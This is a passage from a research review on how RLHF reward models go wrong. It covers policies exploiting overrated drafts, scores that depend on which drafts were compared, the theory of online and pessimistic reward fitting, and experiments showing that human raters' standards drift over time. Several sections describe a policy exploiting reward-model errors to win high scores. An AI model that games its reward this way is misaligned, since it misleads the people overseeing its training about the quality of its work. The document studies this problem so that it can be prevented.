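When σ and λ are both 1, that is 1 point. Halving the penalty (λ) doubles this amount, and doubling the size of the errors (σ) quadruples it.

The errors probably also vary in size between kinds of draft. When two kinds of memo are evenly matched, n comparisons between them estimate the gap in their scores with a standard error of about 2/√n, which is 0.1 after 400 comparisons and 0.5 after 16. Suppose 90 of the 100 drafts are of a familiar kind, scored with errors of standard deviation 0.5, and 10 are of an unfamiliar kind, with a standard deviation of 2. An unfamiliar draft then gets the top score about 95% of the time, and the winner's score is about 3 points too high. Selecting the top-scoring draft therefore moves the policy towards the kinds of draft that the reward model scores least accurately.

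Training can move the policy far from where it started. Dong and colleagues, citing the training runs of Bai and colleagues, report that drafts were on average more than e^25 (about 72 billion) times as probable under the trained policy as under the starting one. Comparisons gathered from the starting policy would contain almost no drafts like these.

More labels from the starting policy may not help, because several reward functions can fit the same judgments. Casper and colleagues note that this can happen even with unlimited training data. In the earlier example, if every January memo with a bold recommendation also had good evidence for it, the supervisor's choices cannot show whether she was rewarding the boldness or the evidence, however many January memos she compares. A few comparisons that included bold recommendations without evidence would settle the question.

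### Scores that depend on what was compared

More labels of the right kind can remedy the problems described so far. Munos, Valko and colleagues (2024), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, identify a problem that remains even with unlimited labels for every kind of draft. If the supervisor's real preferences do not fit the Bradley–Terry formula exactly, the best-fitting scores depend on how often each draft appeared in the comparisons.

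Their argument starts from a property of the fitted model. Let a policy π write pairs of drafts, let the supervisor judge an unlimited number of pairs, and let r^π be the scores that fit her choices best. Then for every draft that π can write,

predicted chance of beating a random draft from π = true chance of beating a random draft from π

The fitted model gets these averages right, but it can get individual pairs wrong. A higher score always means a higher predicted chance of winning, so the model ranks drafts by how often they actually beat drafts from π.

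Theorem 2 in the paper's appendix then says the following. Suppose that for some policy π the fitted model gives the wrong probability for a pair of drafts y and y′. Then there is another policy π′, able to write the same drafts as π, for which

r^π(y) − r^π(y′) ≠ r^π′(y) − r^π′(y′)

To prove that the scores depend on the policy, Munos and colleagues construct a policy π′ that writes y′ more often and every other draft half as often. The old scores gave the wrong preference probability for y against y′. That pair counts for more under π′, so the old scores also give the wrong average probability for y against drafts from π′. Scores fitted to π′ must give the correct average, so they must differ from the old ones. The proof shows only that the score gap changes between y and at least one other draft, which need not be y′, but that is enough to prove the claim.

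Cyclic preferences illustrate the effect. Suppose the supervisor prefers memo A to B, B to C, and C to A, each 70 per cent of the time. No set of scores can represent these preferences. The table gives the best-fitting scores for three policies, with the average score set to zero.

| Share of A, B and C in the drafts | Score of A | Score of B | Score of C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10%, 80%, 10% | 0.58 | 0 | −0.58 |
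| 10%, 10%, 80% | −0.58 | 0.58 | 0 |
| One third each | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When most of the policy's drafts are B, memo A ranks first because it usually beats B. A wins 64 per cent of its comparisons with the policy's drafts, while B wins 50 per cent and C wins 36 per cent. The resulting scores imply that A would beat C 76 per cent of the time, but it would actually do so only 30 per cent of the time. This error barely affects the fit because A and C are rarely compared. When most drafts are C, A ranks last because it usually loses to C.

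Suppose the policy trains on these scores, with new comparisons collected each round. A policy that mostly writes B learns to write A. When most drafts are A, the comparisons rank C highest, so the policy learns to write C. When most drafts are C, the comparisons rank B highest, so after three rounds the policy mostly writes B again. The supervisor's preferences have not changed, and each reward model was the best possible fit to the newest data.

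Munos and colleagues acknowledge an old dispute over whether individual people have cyclic preferences, but a group can have them even if none of its members does. In their example, three people each have a consistent ranking of three answers. The first ranks them 3, 1, 2, the second 2, 3, 1, and the third 1, 2, 3. Two of the three prefer answer 1 to answer 2, two prefer 2 to 3, and two prefer 3 to 1. If their choices were pooled to train a reward model, the training data would contain a cycle.

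The theorem also applies when preferences do not form a cycle. Suppose the supervisor prefers A to B, B to C and A to C, each 70 per cent of the time. Under Bradley–Terry, the first two figures imply that A beats C about 84 per cent of the time, so the formula does not fit. With equal numbers of all three memos, the fitted gap between A and B is 0.58, and it rises towards 0.85 as C becomes rare. The ranking stays the same here, but the fitted strength of the preference changes. The theorem does not give a general size for the effect, which could be small when the formula is nearly right.

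### Comparing drafts without scoring them

Munos and colleagues propose replacing the reward model with a pairwise preference model, which takes two drafts together and predicts which one a person would choose. It can learn that A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. With unlimited data and enough flexibility to represent any pattern, the model's best prediction for each pair in the data is the true probability that a person prefers one draft to the other, regardless of how often the pair appeared.

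Real preference models have limited data and flexibility, so, as Munos and colleagues concede, their accuracy on a pair still depends on how many similar pairs were in the training data. A preference model can therefore overrate an unfamiliar draft just as a reward model can, and a policy trained against it will learn to produce such drafts. Modeling pairs removes the dependence on training data that comes from reducing preferences to single scores, but not the dependence that comes from sparse data. Munos and colleagues expect that a preference model can be kept between rounds and updated with new comparisons, whereas a reward model would need to be relearned completely, but they don't measure this.

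Dong and colleagues trained both kinds of model from the same 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on the same data. The preference model scored 94.7 per cent on a benchmark's reasoning pairs, compared with 86.4 per cent for the other model, and the two were within about two points on the other three categories. This supports the pairwise design in general, but it does not show which model would remain more accurate after the policy had changed.

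Without a single score to maximize, a policy also needs a new objective. Munos and colleagues use the Nash equilibrium, here a policy that no other policy beats more than half the time. In the cyclic example, this policy writes A, B and C a third of the time each. They prove that their algorithm, Nash-MD, approaches the equilibrium of a version of the problem with a KL penalty of strength τ. After T steps, the KL divergence between its policy and that equilibrium is at most 8/(τ²(T + 1)). The proof assumes a fixed preference model, so it covers the training of the policy but not errors in the preference model.

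### Errors that remove their own evidence

The reward model shapes the policy, and the policy determines what the next reward model learns from. Casper and colleagues call this "auto-induced distributional shift", a term they take from Krueger and colleagues (2020). Features that the reward model overrates become more common in the feedback data, and features that it underrates disappear. Online collection should correct an overrated kind of memo, since the agent writes more of them and the supervisor judges them, but feedback can do little to correct the error once the policy no longer writes varied alternatives.

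Suppose the supervisor prefers memos with tables to memos in plain prose by a gap of 1, so she would choose the table 73 per cent of the time. After a few unlucky comparisons, the reward model scores tables 1 point below prose. The starting policy wrote equal numbers of each. With λ at 0.5, the trained policy uses tables in about 12 per cent of memos, and about 21 per cent of random pairs contain one memo of each kind, so the supervisor will soon correct the mistake. With λ at 0.1, the policy uses a table in about one memo in 22,000. Only about one pair in 11,000 then contains both kinds, so she could judge a thousand new pairs without seeing a table.

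Her choices between two prose memos contain no information about tables. The reward model predicts those choices well, so it would look accurate on every new batch while the agent kept writing in the format she likes less. Absolute ratings would not reveal the mistake either if the prose memos were good enough to score decently.

As a precaution, a developer can include drafts that the current policy would rarely write, either by saving some from earlier rounds or by asking for them deliberately. Dong and colleagues' general procedure allows this because the two drafts in each pair can come from different policies.

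### How often to collect new judgments

The developer also has to decide how long to train between one batch of judgments and the next. According to Casper and colleagues, collecting new judgments too often wastes information in the labels, while collecting them too rarely leads the policy to produce outputs that the reward model scores unreliably.

Suppose the supervisor can make 1,200 comparisons in a year. With twelve monthly batches of 100, each batch would estimate the gap between two evenly matched kinds of memo with a standard error of about 0.2. If the policy has hardly changed since the previous batch, most of these comparisons repeat her earlier judgments. Three batches of 400 would each reduce the standard error to about 0.1, but the policy would train against each reward model for four months instead of one, giving it four times as long to exploit the model's errors. While her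 standard is fixed, old labels stay accurate and the developer can pool all the batches, which favours smaller, more frequent ones. The right interval still depends on how fast the policy changes, which varies with the penalty and the length of training.

Elapsed time is therefore a poor guide to how inaccurate a reward model has become. Casper and colleagues suggest measuring how far the policy has moved in KL divergence, or training several reward models on the same judgments and measuring how much they disagree, which tends to increase where data are sparse. Neither signal is proof, since a policy can move a long way and improve, and several models can share a mistake if the data caused it. Casper and colleagues warn that overoptimisation is hard to detect without human labels for the kind of drafts the policy now produces.

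### What theory promises for online collection

The theory of online collection concerns the loop described earlier, in which each round adds judgments of the current policy's drafts to all those from earlier rounds. Dong and colleagues argue that a fixed dataset cannot cover all possible prompts and responses, and that new data extend its coverage as the policy moves. They cite a 2023 paper by Xiong and colleagues for the detailed theory. Because human judgments cost too much, Dong and colleagues replaced the human labeler in their own training with a model fitted to public datasets, so the labeler did stay the same.

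Merely repeating the loop doesn't ensure that the policy tries things the reward model has underrated. Cen, Mei and colleagues (2024), in *Value-Incentivized Preference Optimization*, build this into the fitting of the reward model, which minimises

error in predicting past choices − α × best penalised reward that any policy could achieve

Among reward functions that explain the past choices about equally well, the second term favours the one under which the policy could earn the highest reward. If the past choices are consistent with tables being excellent, the reward model gives tables high scores and the policy writes some. The supervisor's next judgments then show whether those scores were right.

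Cen and colleagues prove a bound on total regret, added up over T rounds. Leaving out constant and logarithmic factors, it is at most of the order of

e^(2C + C/λ) × √(κdT)

As before, d is the number of features. C bounds the size of the reward function's parameters, and κ depends on a reference distribution the developer chooses and can be as low as 1. Total regret grows with √T, so average regret per round shrinks with 1/√T, and quadrupling the number of rounds halves it. Collecting M comparisons per round instead of one divides the bound by √M.

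The exponential factor makes the bound much weaker in practice. With C at 1, the factor is about 20 when λ is 1 and about 163,000 when λ is 0.1. In the second case, the bound would not be useful until training had run for billions of rounds. When λ is 0.001, the value Bai and colleagues used, the bound is uninformative. The theorem shows that the method eventually learns under its assumptions, but it gives no usable estimate of how many judgments an office would need.

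Exploration also makes early results worse. In a simulation with ten options and randomly assigned rewards, averaged over 50 runs, Cen and colleagues' method lost slightly more than ordinary fitting during the first 100 rounds but less in the long run. A supervisor would notice some odd memos early on.

For a fixed dataset of N comparisons, Cen and colleagues prove that the gap to the best policy shrinks with 1/√N, the usual rate when preferences don't change. This requires the data to cover the features of the drafts that the best policy would write. If the best policy relies on a feature on which no two compared drafts differed, the term that measures coverage grows with √N and cancels the improvement, so the bound on the gap never shrinks, however many judgments the developer collects. This result supports online collection, because new drafts can supply the missing variation.

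*SAIL* (Ding, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2024) formalises the feedback between the reward model and the policy as a bilevel problem, in which one optimisation sits inside another. The outer problem is to choose a reward function that predicts the supervisor's choices. The inner problem is to find the best policy for that reward function, and this policy writes the drafts used to test the reward function's predictions. Ordinary iterated training treats each batch of drafts as given, whereas the training step in the bilevel version accounts for how a change to the reward function changes the drafts.

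Solving this directly would take too much computation for a large language model. Ding and colleagues use the link between reward and policy that underlies DPO to reduce it to a single objective, whose gradient has two parts. The first is the usual DPO step, which makes the preferred draft more likely relative to the rejected one. The second shifts the policy towards writing pairs where it confidently predicts the right winner. Ding and colleagues interpret the second part as encouraging varied drafts. But the objective measures how predictable the supervisor's choices are, so a low loss doesn't by itself mean that the memos are good.

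The introduction to the paper's June 2024 version claims convergence to the ground truth "with provable guarantees", but the paper states no theorem or bound and gives only experimental evidence. On a model with half a billion parameters, two versions of the method that generated new answers during training raised the win rate by about 11 percentage points over DPO, with GPT-4 as judge. One let the policy label its own answers, and the other used a fixed reward model. Neither used new human judgments, so the results are little evidence of how well fresh human labels would correct a stale reward model.

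### If the labeler does change

All of this theory assumes a labeler who does not change. Dong and colleagues and Ding and colleagues model the labeler as a fixed preference function. Cen and colleagues assume one true reward function, and Munos and colleagues assume that each reviewer is drawn at random from a fixed population. If a labeler becomes equally stricter about all outputs, her side-by-side choices stay the same, so the guarantees still hold. They fail if she changes her priorities or becomes less careful.

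Suppose a reviewer prefers long memos to short ones 73 per cent of the time for 100 rounds, and then prefers short ones 73 per cent of the time. Each round supplies the same number of comparisons between the two, and the developer pools them all, as Dong and colleagues and Cen and colleagues do. The pooled data favour long memos until round 200. The policy therefore keeps writing long memos for 100 rounds after her preference changes, and the total loss over that period grows in proportion to its length, not to its square root. If she had held her first preference for 1,000 rounds, the delay would have been 1,000 rounds. It could be even longer if the policy stopped writing short memos. Giving older labels less weight shortens the delay but makes the estimates noisier.

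With a fixed dataset, the delay never ends. The guarantee still holds, but it applies to the supervisor's preferences at the time of labeling, so more labels collected in January bring the policy closer to what the supervisor wanted in January.

A small change in the mix of reviewers can completely change a policy's output. Munos and colleagues give an example with three types of reviewer in nearly equal numbers, whose combined preferences form a cycle. When the first type makes up slightly less than a third of the pool, the reward model gives one answer the highest score, and a policy that maximises the score writes only that answer. When the share rises slightly above a third, the policy switches entirely to another answer. The Nash equilibrium changes only slightly, and each answer's probability stays close to a third.

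### Pessimistic reward models

When new judgments are too expensive, a developer can instead make the reward model conservatively score outputs missing from its training data. Cen and colleagues do this for fixed datasets by reversing the sign of the second term in their formula. Among reward functions that fit the data, the method then favours one that assigns the policy a lower reward. The reversal makes sense because there will be no new labels to correct an optimistic estimate.

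Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*, apply the idea to a reward model that has already been trained. They call their method PET, for pessimistic reward fine-tuning. In each step, the same starting policy writes several drafts for a prompt and the current reward model picks the one it scores highest, much as in the example of the 100 drafts. The reward model then adjusts its parameters to reduce

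(score of the selected drafts − score of reference drafts) + β × error in predicting past choices

The first part lowers the scores of the outputs most likely to be selected. The second part keeps the model from lowering scores that the supervisor's choices support. If a draft scores highly only because no data contradicts that score, its score falls, and the model still fits the data almost as well.

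A policy can then train on the pessimistic scores without a KL penalty. Xu and colleagues consider the penalty crude because it discourages every large departure from the starting policy, even one the data support. On a standard dataset of Reddit post summaries, selecting summaries by their pessimistic scores raised the win rate against human-written summaries from 32.0 to 39.2 per cent. A policy trained on those scores also performed well despite a high KL divergence from the dataset, so high divergence alone is not a reliable sign of overoptimisation.

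Xu and colleagues prove that selection by the pessimistic scores does about as well as selection by any other reward model, provided that the dataset covers the drafts the other model would select. Cen and colleagues' result for fixed datasets has the same condition. If β is too large, the model hardly changes and continues to overrate some drafts, but if β is too small, the model becomes too pessimistic and rejects good ones.

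Pessimism also leaves the other problems unsolved. The model still gives each draft a single score, so its scores can depend on which drafts the supervisor compared, and it still learns only from the preferences she had when she compared them. If the agent discovers a much better way to lay out a memo, a pessimistic model will tend to give it a low score, as it does the bad experiments, because the old judgments don't distinguish between them.

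## Experiments in which people judge the same material again

To find out whether reviewers' standards change, researchers ask people to judge the same material twice, or to judge material of equal quality at two different times. Formal models can show only how such a change would affect training.

### When bad examples become rare

As an agent improves, its supervisor sees fewer bad drafts. Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018), in *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*, tested how people's judgments change when the thing they are looking for becomes rare. In the first of seven studies, 21 Harvard students looked at 1,000 dots, one at a time for half a second each, and said whether each one was blue. The colours ran from very purple to very blue. For about half the students, chosen at random, each dot was equally likely to come from the purple or blue half of the range throughout.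 For the others, the share from the blue half began to fall after 200 dots and was 6 per cent from dot 351 onwards.

Students who saw the steady mix judged each colour at the end much as they had at the start. Those who saw fewer and fewer blue dots began to call some in-between dots blue that they had earlier called not blue. Levari and colleagues named this *prevalence-induced concept change*, in which people widen a category when clear examples of it become scarce. It also works in reverse. In a study of 22 students, those who saw more and more blue dots narrowed their idea of blue.

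The effect appeared with more complex judgments too. As threatening faces became rare in a series of 800, students began to see neutral faces as threatening. In the task closest to reviewing memos, 84 students played members of an ethics board and approved or rejected 240 short research proposals. The researchers had used other people's ratings to sort the proposals into ethical, ambiguous and unethical. One ambiguous proposal was to give people a plant that causes itching and present it as a remedy for itching. For some students, unethical proposals fell from a third of the total to about 4 per cent. Those students rejected more of the ambiguous proposals among the last 48 than among the first 48, while students who saw a steady mix did not.

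Students were randomly assigned to see the mix change or not, so the change must have caused the shift. However, the proposals averaged only 25 words, and the students judged proposals with similar ratings at the two times, not necessarily the same ones. Levari and colleagues report the effects as regression coefficients, which don't convert into points on a marking scale.

### Warnings, payment and feedback

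A supervisor who knows about the effect may still be unable to resist it. Levari and colleagues told one set of students that blue dots would become less common, and their judgements still shifted. In another study, with 91 students, they asked some to judge each colour consistently throughout, and gave others the same instruction plus the offer of a $10 bonus for the five most consistent. Both groups still shifted. Compared with students who had no such instruction, the coefficient for the shift was about 30 per cent smaller with the bonus and about 27 per cent larger with the instruction alone. A sudden drop in blue dots changed judgements about as much as a gradual one. In a Harvard release that Medical Xpress (2018) published, Gilbert said that being aware of the problem was not enough to prevent it, and that nobody yet knew what would be enough.

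In *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions*, Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021) found that feedback reverses the effect. In tasks such as screening luggage for weapons, people become less likely to report a target when targets are rare, which is the opposite of what happened with the dots. The researchers suspected that feedback explained the difference, so they had people judge 600 dots while learning after each one whether they were right, and another 600 without feedback. In both conditions, the share of blue dots dropped from 50 to 10 per cent. The 51 people in the analysis widened their idea of blue without feedback and narrowed it with feedback.

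Lyu and colleagues suggest that people without feedback notice they are saying "blue" less often and compensate by saying it more, while people with feedback notice that more of their mistakes are false alarms and become more cautious. In both conditions, the threshold for saying "blue" moved, but the ability to tell the colours apart hardly changed. This helps to distinguish a stricter standard from closer reading, at least for dots, although a dot shown for half a second leaves little to read more closely.

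In a second experiment, 48 people sorted rounded and bumpy shapes. The results were similar, except that people who began with feedback did not widen the category when the feedback stopped. Early feedback may protect against the shift for a while, but it did not with the dots.

If a supervisor approves a bad memo, the director may send it back. But the director never sees the acceptable memos she rejects, so nobody tells her when she is too strict. This one-sided feedback could make her stricter.

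### A supervisor who sees fewer bad drafts

Range-frequency theory, described earlier, is one explanation of the shift. Albrecht and Spektor explain in their 2025 conference paper *Prevalence-Induced Concept Change* that an ambiguous item ranks lower among recent items when the clearly bad ones disappear. As an example of how this could affect the supervisor, suppose she reads 30 memos a month, with bad ones at quality 3, borderline ones at 5 and good ones at 8. She gives equal weight to range and rank, and rejects any memo she judges below 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1.

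| Month | Bad | Borderline | Good | Judgment of a borderline memo | Memos rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | 10 | 10 | 10 | 0.37 | 10 |
| July | 1 | 14 | 15 | 0.22 | 15 |
| July, with the one bad memo at quality 0 | 1 | 14 | 15 | 0.33 | 1 |

The number of bad memos falls from 10 to 1, yet she rejects more memos in July than in January. The jump is so large because the borderline memos are identical, so she starts rejecting all of them at once. If their quality varied, she would start rejecting only some. A reward model trained on her July labels would learn that memos like those she used to approve are unacceptable. The same shift should do less harm to side-by-side choices, for the reasons given earlier, but none of these experiments tested such choices.

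In the last row, one very bad memo widens the range and brings the borderline memos back above the bar. Albrecht and Spektor report that a 2022 paper by Levari found something similar in people. When the range of the rare category widened as its members became scarcer, the effect shrank or disappeared. A developer might therefore mix a few very bad drafts into a reviewer's pile, though too many could make her lenient.

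It is less clear how widely the effect applies. Albrecht and Spektor cite work by Devine and colleagues that found it in judgments of women's body size but not men's, a difference that range and rank alone don't explain. Albrecht and Spektor also trained a small neural network on sequences in which one category became rare, and the network favoured the category that had become common. A simulation that used such a network in place of the supervisor would therefore get the direction of the effect wrong. Lyu and colleagues repeated the dot study but not the proposal study. According to FORRT's *Prevalence-induced concept change*, a page on a site where scientists nominate studies for replication, a researcher is looking for collaborators to repeat the 2018 work.

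### The same research idea three weeks later

Levari's students made hundreds of quick decisions in one sitting. In *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025) used longer written material and waited longer before asking again. They recruited 63 researchers at Duke University, including 21 faculty members, who each completed two surveys a median of 23 days apart. Each survey contained six research ideas from an AI system and one control idea from a published paper close to the researcher's field, which a language model had put into the same format. The control was the same in both surveys, and the researchers did not know that an idea would return. The researchers gave each idea an overall score from 0 to 10 and rated it on eight qualities, such as originality and clarity, for a total of 7,938 ratings.

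The average overall mark for the control rose by 0.44 points (95 per cent interval −0.12 to 1.01), which is not statistically significant. Under different rules for excluding outliers, the rise ranged from 0.31 to 0.48 points and was significant in only some analyses. If the rise is real, the researchers became more lenient, whereas the experiments with dots and proposals suggest that a supervisor who sees fewer bad drafts will become stricter. Given how much individual marks varied, a study would need about 200 researchers to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting an average shift of this size.

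The study gives much firmer evidence that individual marks are unstable. Test–retest reliability, which is 1 when the two sets of marks agree perfectly, was 0.59 for the overall mark, with an interval from 0.35 to 0.76. It was lowest for clarity, at 0.28. Zhang and colleagues calculate that one researcher's mark for one idea must change by about 4.4 points out of 10 before anyone can be confident that the change is more than noise. If the supervisor's marks are as noisy, a drop from 7 to 4 on a saved memo doesn't show that she has become stricter.

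Practice with the survey might explain a rise in marks, so Zhang and colleagues had a separate group of 24 researchers mark the same seven ideas twice. The second marks were on average 0.13 points higher than the first, with an interval from −0.24 to 0.51. This suggests that practice has little effect, but the interval is too wide to rule out a rise of 0.44.

The researchers' priorities seemed steadier than their marks. Zhang and colleagues estimated how strongly each of the eight qualities influenced the overall mark and found no significant change between surveys. The smallest corrected p-value was 0.071, close to the usual cut-off of 0.05, so the study doesn't prove that priorities stayed the same. Steady priorities would help training on comparisons, which cancel a shift in leniency but not a change in priorities.

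The study also included something like one round of training. For each researcher, the AI system generated 100 candidate ideas, and an automated evaluator chose six for the first survey. Zhang and colleagues then fitted the evaluator to faculty members' marks from that survey, and it chose six ideas from the same 100 for the second. The training therefore affected only how the system selected ideas, not how it wrote them. The second set scored 0.29 points higher than the first.

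The unchanged control had risen by more than that. Subtracting each researcher's change on the control, as in the saved-draft correction described earlier, turned the gain of 0.29 into a loss of 0.16, with an interval from −0.77 to 0.45. Zhang and colleagues conclude that fitting the evaluator to one set of marks produced only a transient gain. Their figures support a weaker conclusion, because the corrected interval includes both zero and 0.29, so the new selection may have been as good as the raw marks suggested. The correction relies on one control idea per person, and the noise in those marks carries over into the result.

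The two sets also shared an average of 2.78 of their six ideas, which left less room for improvement. Among ideas that appeared in only one survey, the raw gain was 0.57 points and the corrected gain was 0.12, again not significant. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a future study include a group who see ideas from the unfitted evaluator in the second survey. Comparing the two groups would show the effect of the fitting without relying on a single control idea. The study shows how easily a manager could mistake a general rise in marks for progress by the system.

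### Criteria that form during grading

The Duke researchers rated ideas on scales with written definitions, but in much everyday work, people start grading before anyone has settled the criteria. Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024), in *Who Validates the Validators?*, watched people work out their criteria as they graded. The researchers had built EvalGen, a tool that helps developers create automatic checks for a language model's outputs. It suggests criteria, which the user can edit, and asks the user to grade some outputs as good or bad. It then selects the version of each check that agrees best with those grades.

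Nine practitioners who build products with language models each tried the tool for up to 40 minutes while thinking aloud. In the task the researchers supplied, a model had extracted up to three well-known people or other entities from each of 100 tweets and written a sentence about each entity. The model was instructed not to extract hashtags.

Shankar and colleagues found that grading outputs changed people's criteria, which they call *criteria drift*. Five of the nine participants wanted to add a criterion when they saw a new kind of bad output, and five reinterpreted criteria they already had. Two participants at first rejected any output with an entity that wasn't a proper noun, but after seeing more outputs, they wanted to require only that most of the entities be proper nouns. Another noticed that the model sometimes wrote "Nike" where the tweet had "#Nike", was no longer sure whether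 that broke the rule on hashtags, and said, "I think it's hard to know until you see it."

In the proper-noun example, the standard fell to fit what the model usually produced, which is a different risk from the rising standard in the dot experiments. If most of an agent's memos share a fault, the supervisor may stop counting it as a fault, and her later approvals would train the reward model to accept it.

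One of the two participants in that example also said twice that they had marked an output as bad only to be consistent with their earlier grades, so the recorded grades looked steadier than the participant's opinion was. The same thing can happen when a reviewer recognises a saved draft.

The study shows that criteria drift can happen but not how common or how large it is. The nine participants volunteered in response to a Twitter post, and nearly all worked on the same task. Shankar and colleagues recorded what participants said and did, but did not measure how many grades would have changed if participants had regraded the outputs later. Participants also did not have time to revise their criteria many times. Shankar and colleagues doubt that the criteria would settle with more time, because new outputs keep raising new questions, much as new cases do for a court. They may be right, but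 what they observed in 40 minutes is equally consistent with criteria that change a lot in the first hour and very little afterwards.

### The effect of the previous item

A reviewer's standard might also change from one draft to the next. In a *contrast* effect, an excellent memo makes the next one look worse. In the assimilation described earlier, also called *anchoring*, an excellent memo makes the next one look better. Levari and colleagues cite earlier studies of contrast in judging crimes and speed dates, and one of both contrast and assimilation in scoring Olympic performances. A developer therefore can't assume whether the previous draft will raise or lower a mark.

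In a small test on written work in the Duke study, Zhang and colleagues checked whether the control idea's mark changed when better ideas came before it in the survey. They found no significant effect of the preceding ideas or of the control's position. But an evaluator had chosen all the AI ideas from near the top of its ranking, so they may have differed too little in quality to produce much contrast. The analysis also had only two marks for the control from each researcher.

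Even if reading one draft affects how the next is judged, a random order would keep that effect from consistently favouring one kind of draft. But if the order were fixed so that a supervisor always re-marked January's memos straight after reading July's, a temporary contrast effect could look like a lasting rise in her standard.

### Annotators who did not adapt

A study of written route directions can serve as a counterexample to reviewer drift. In *On the Evaluation of Vision-and-Language Navigation Instructions*, Zhao, Anderson and colleagues (2021) asked 37 people to follow directions through photographed buildings on a computer. Some directions came from people, some from trained models and some from a program that filled in templates. The researchers also deliberately introduced errors into some of the human directions, for example by swapping "left" and "right". Over 11,886 attempts,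 about 320 per person, they found that the annotators' performance stayed consistent, with no sign of adaptation.

That finding concerns how well people followed the directions. Their standards would show up in the 1-to-5 quality ratings they gave after each attempt, and the two measures can disagree. On the same routes, people rated one model's directions higher on average than human directions with swapped words (3.83 against 3.67), but they reached the goal less often with the model's directions (48 per cent of the time against 59 per cent). A person could therefore follow directions equally well all year while coming to rate them more harshly or more generously.

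The directions also came from a fixed set of sources, none of which improved during the study. The annotators were in much the same position as the students in Levari's study who saw a steady mix of dots, and those students' judgments did not shift either. These flat results don't rule out that the annotators' standard would shift if the material improved.

### From one session to months of memos

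None of these experiments provides a figure that a developer could use to correct a supervisor's marks. The clearest causal evidence comes from the experiments that changed the mix of dots, faces and proposals, but those measured yes-or-no decisions. The Duke study used a marking scale, and its estimate of the average shift ranges from a slight fall to a rise of a full point. The direction of the shift also varies with the conditions. People widened a category when they received no feedback and narrowed it when they did, and EvalGen's users both added criteria and relaxed them.

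How the results apply to months of work depends on whether a shift lasts. Albrecht and Spektor point out that this is still unclear, because people may permanently redraw a category or may only be responding to what they have seen recently. A temporary shift might fade before each batch of drafts if a supervisor spends most of her week on other people's writing, whereas small lasting shifts could add up over many rounds. Levari's students took part in a single session, and the Duke researchers saw at most 13 different ideas, up to 12 of them from a system whose second selection may have been no better than its first. Neither group worked for months with a steadily improving model.

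A longer experiment could randomly assign supervisors to work with either an agent that keeps improving or one that stays the same. Both groups would re-mark the same saved drafts. A difference between the groups would show the effect of working with the improving agent, separate from the effects of practice and the passage of time. Estimating one supervisor's average shift to within half a point would take about 80 re-marked drafts if her marks were as noisy as those at Duke.

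## Long records of people judging unchanged work

The experiments described so far lasted from a single session to a few weeks, whereas a supervisor may review an agent's memos for years. Longer records exist outside the laboratory, where visitors to the website Chatbot Arena, examiners marking essays and employers on a freelance marketplace have judged similar work for months or years. Standards changed in all three settings, but the direction and size of the change differed.

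### Fifteen months of votes on fixed models

Visitors to Chatbot Arena write their own prompts, see answers from two models chosen by the site, and vote for one answer, a tie or "both are bad". The site reveals the models' names only after the vote. Chen and colleagues took from the site's public log the 1,260,967 votes cast between May 2023 and August 2024 on pairs of fixed models. Some of these models were dated versions that companies publish as unchanging, such as gpt-4-0613, and others had open weights, which anyone can download. The researchers left out names such as gemini-pro, which can refer to different models over time.

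Their main regression has the form

"both are bad" (1 or 0) = level for that pair of models + β × months since May 2023 + noise

The level for each pair, called a fixed effect, accounts for how good its two models are, so the arrival of better or worse models can't create a trend and β reflects only how votes on the same pair changed. β was 1.71 percentage points a month, on an average of 17.1 per cent, with a standard error of 0.18. The standard error allows for all the votes in a given week to move together, for example after a news story. Without this allowance it would have been 0.07, making the estimate look far more precise than it is.

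If a supervisor's standard drifted at this rate and she rejected 17 per cent of an unchanging agent's pairs of memos in January, she would reject about 27 per cent in July.

Most pairs were on the site for only part of the period. Visitors cast 92 per cent of their votes in 2024, and the typical vote was on a pair that had been there for only about two months. The 15-month trend therefore combines many short, overlapping records. Among the few pairs with at least six months of votes, the rise was 1.10 points a month. Chen and colleagues also found 14 pairs with at least 50 votes both in May to October 2023 and in February to August 2024. The share of "both are bad" votes rose for all 14, from an average of 15.5 per cent to 23.3 per cent, with about five months between the earlier and later votes.

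The site's overall figures did not show this change. A typical model from August 2024 would be expected to score about 78 per cent against a typical one from May 2023. Yet visitors rejected both answers in 19.4 per cent of all votes in the first month and 20.6 per cent in the last. This resembles the earlier example of the supervisor whose ratings level off while the agent keeps improving.

### Harder prompts, altered models and a changing website

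Other things can change even when the same two models are compared. Visitors may have asked harder questions, companies may have run the same model with different settings, and the site's page changed. Chen and colleagues tested these explanations by re-estimating the trend in 28 ways. The trend was positive in all 28 estimates and statistically significant in 27, but its size varied.

| What the estimate controls for or includes | Rise in "both are bad", points a month |
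|---|---|
| Main estimate | 1.71 |
| Controls for language, code, maths and difficulty of prompts | 1.63 |
| Only easy English prompts without follow-up questions | 1.30 |
| Only dated OpenAI and Anthropic models | 1.41 |
| Only models whose answers stayed about the same length | 1.16 |
| Only change between major revisions of the page | 2.61 |
| Only change between any two revisions of the page | 1.03 |
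| Last week of the log left out | 1.56 |

A change in the prompts is the hardest of these explanations to rule out, because the log doesn't contain their text. The researchers relied on a few recorded features, including difficulty tags that a language model had assigned to every prompt by the same written criteria. Together, these explain only about 2 per cent of the variation in votes on a given pair. Chen and colleagues assume that all features of a prompt, recorded or not, could explain at most 2.6 per cent of the variation, and calculate that the unrecorded ones would then have to matter 36 times as much as the recorded ones to account for the whole trend. If the limit were 10 per cent, that figure would fall to 2.7 times. A subset of frequently recurring prompts showed a similar trend of 1.61 points a month, but it had so few votes that the estimate is also consistent with no trend.

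A company can change how a fixed model answers by editing its hidden instructions or limiting how long its answers can be. Chen and colleagues used answer length as a clue to such changes. Of the 40 models they could check, only 8 passed their test for stable length. Answers from one dated version of Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus shortened by about 3 per cent a month, and answers from Meta's Llama 3 70B lengthened by about 6 per cent. Changes in what people asked could also have caused these shifts, although the estimates adjust for prompt length and whether the prompt was in English. Among pairs of length-stable models, the rise in rejections was about a third smaller than the main estimate.

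New buttons or layouts on the voting page do not appear to have caused the rise in rejections. Developers changed the page's code 56 times during the period, but rejections kept rising between changes, and they jumped about as much at arbitrarily chosen dates as at the 11 largest changes. Rejections did jump sharply in the last week of the log, when traffic surged, but leaving out that week lowers the estimate only to 1.56.

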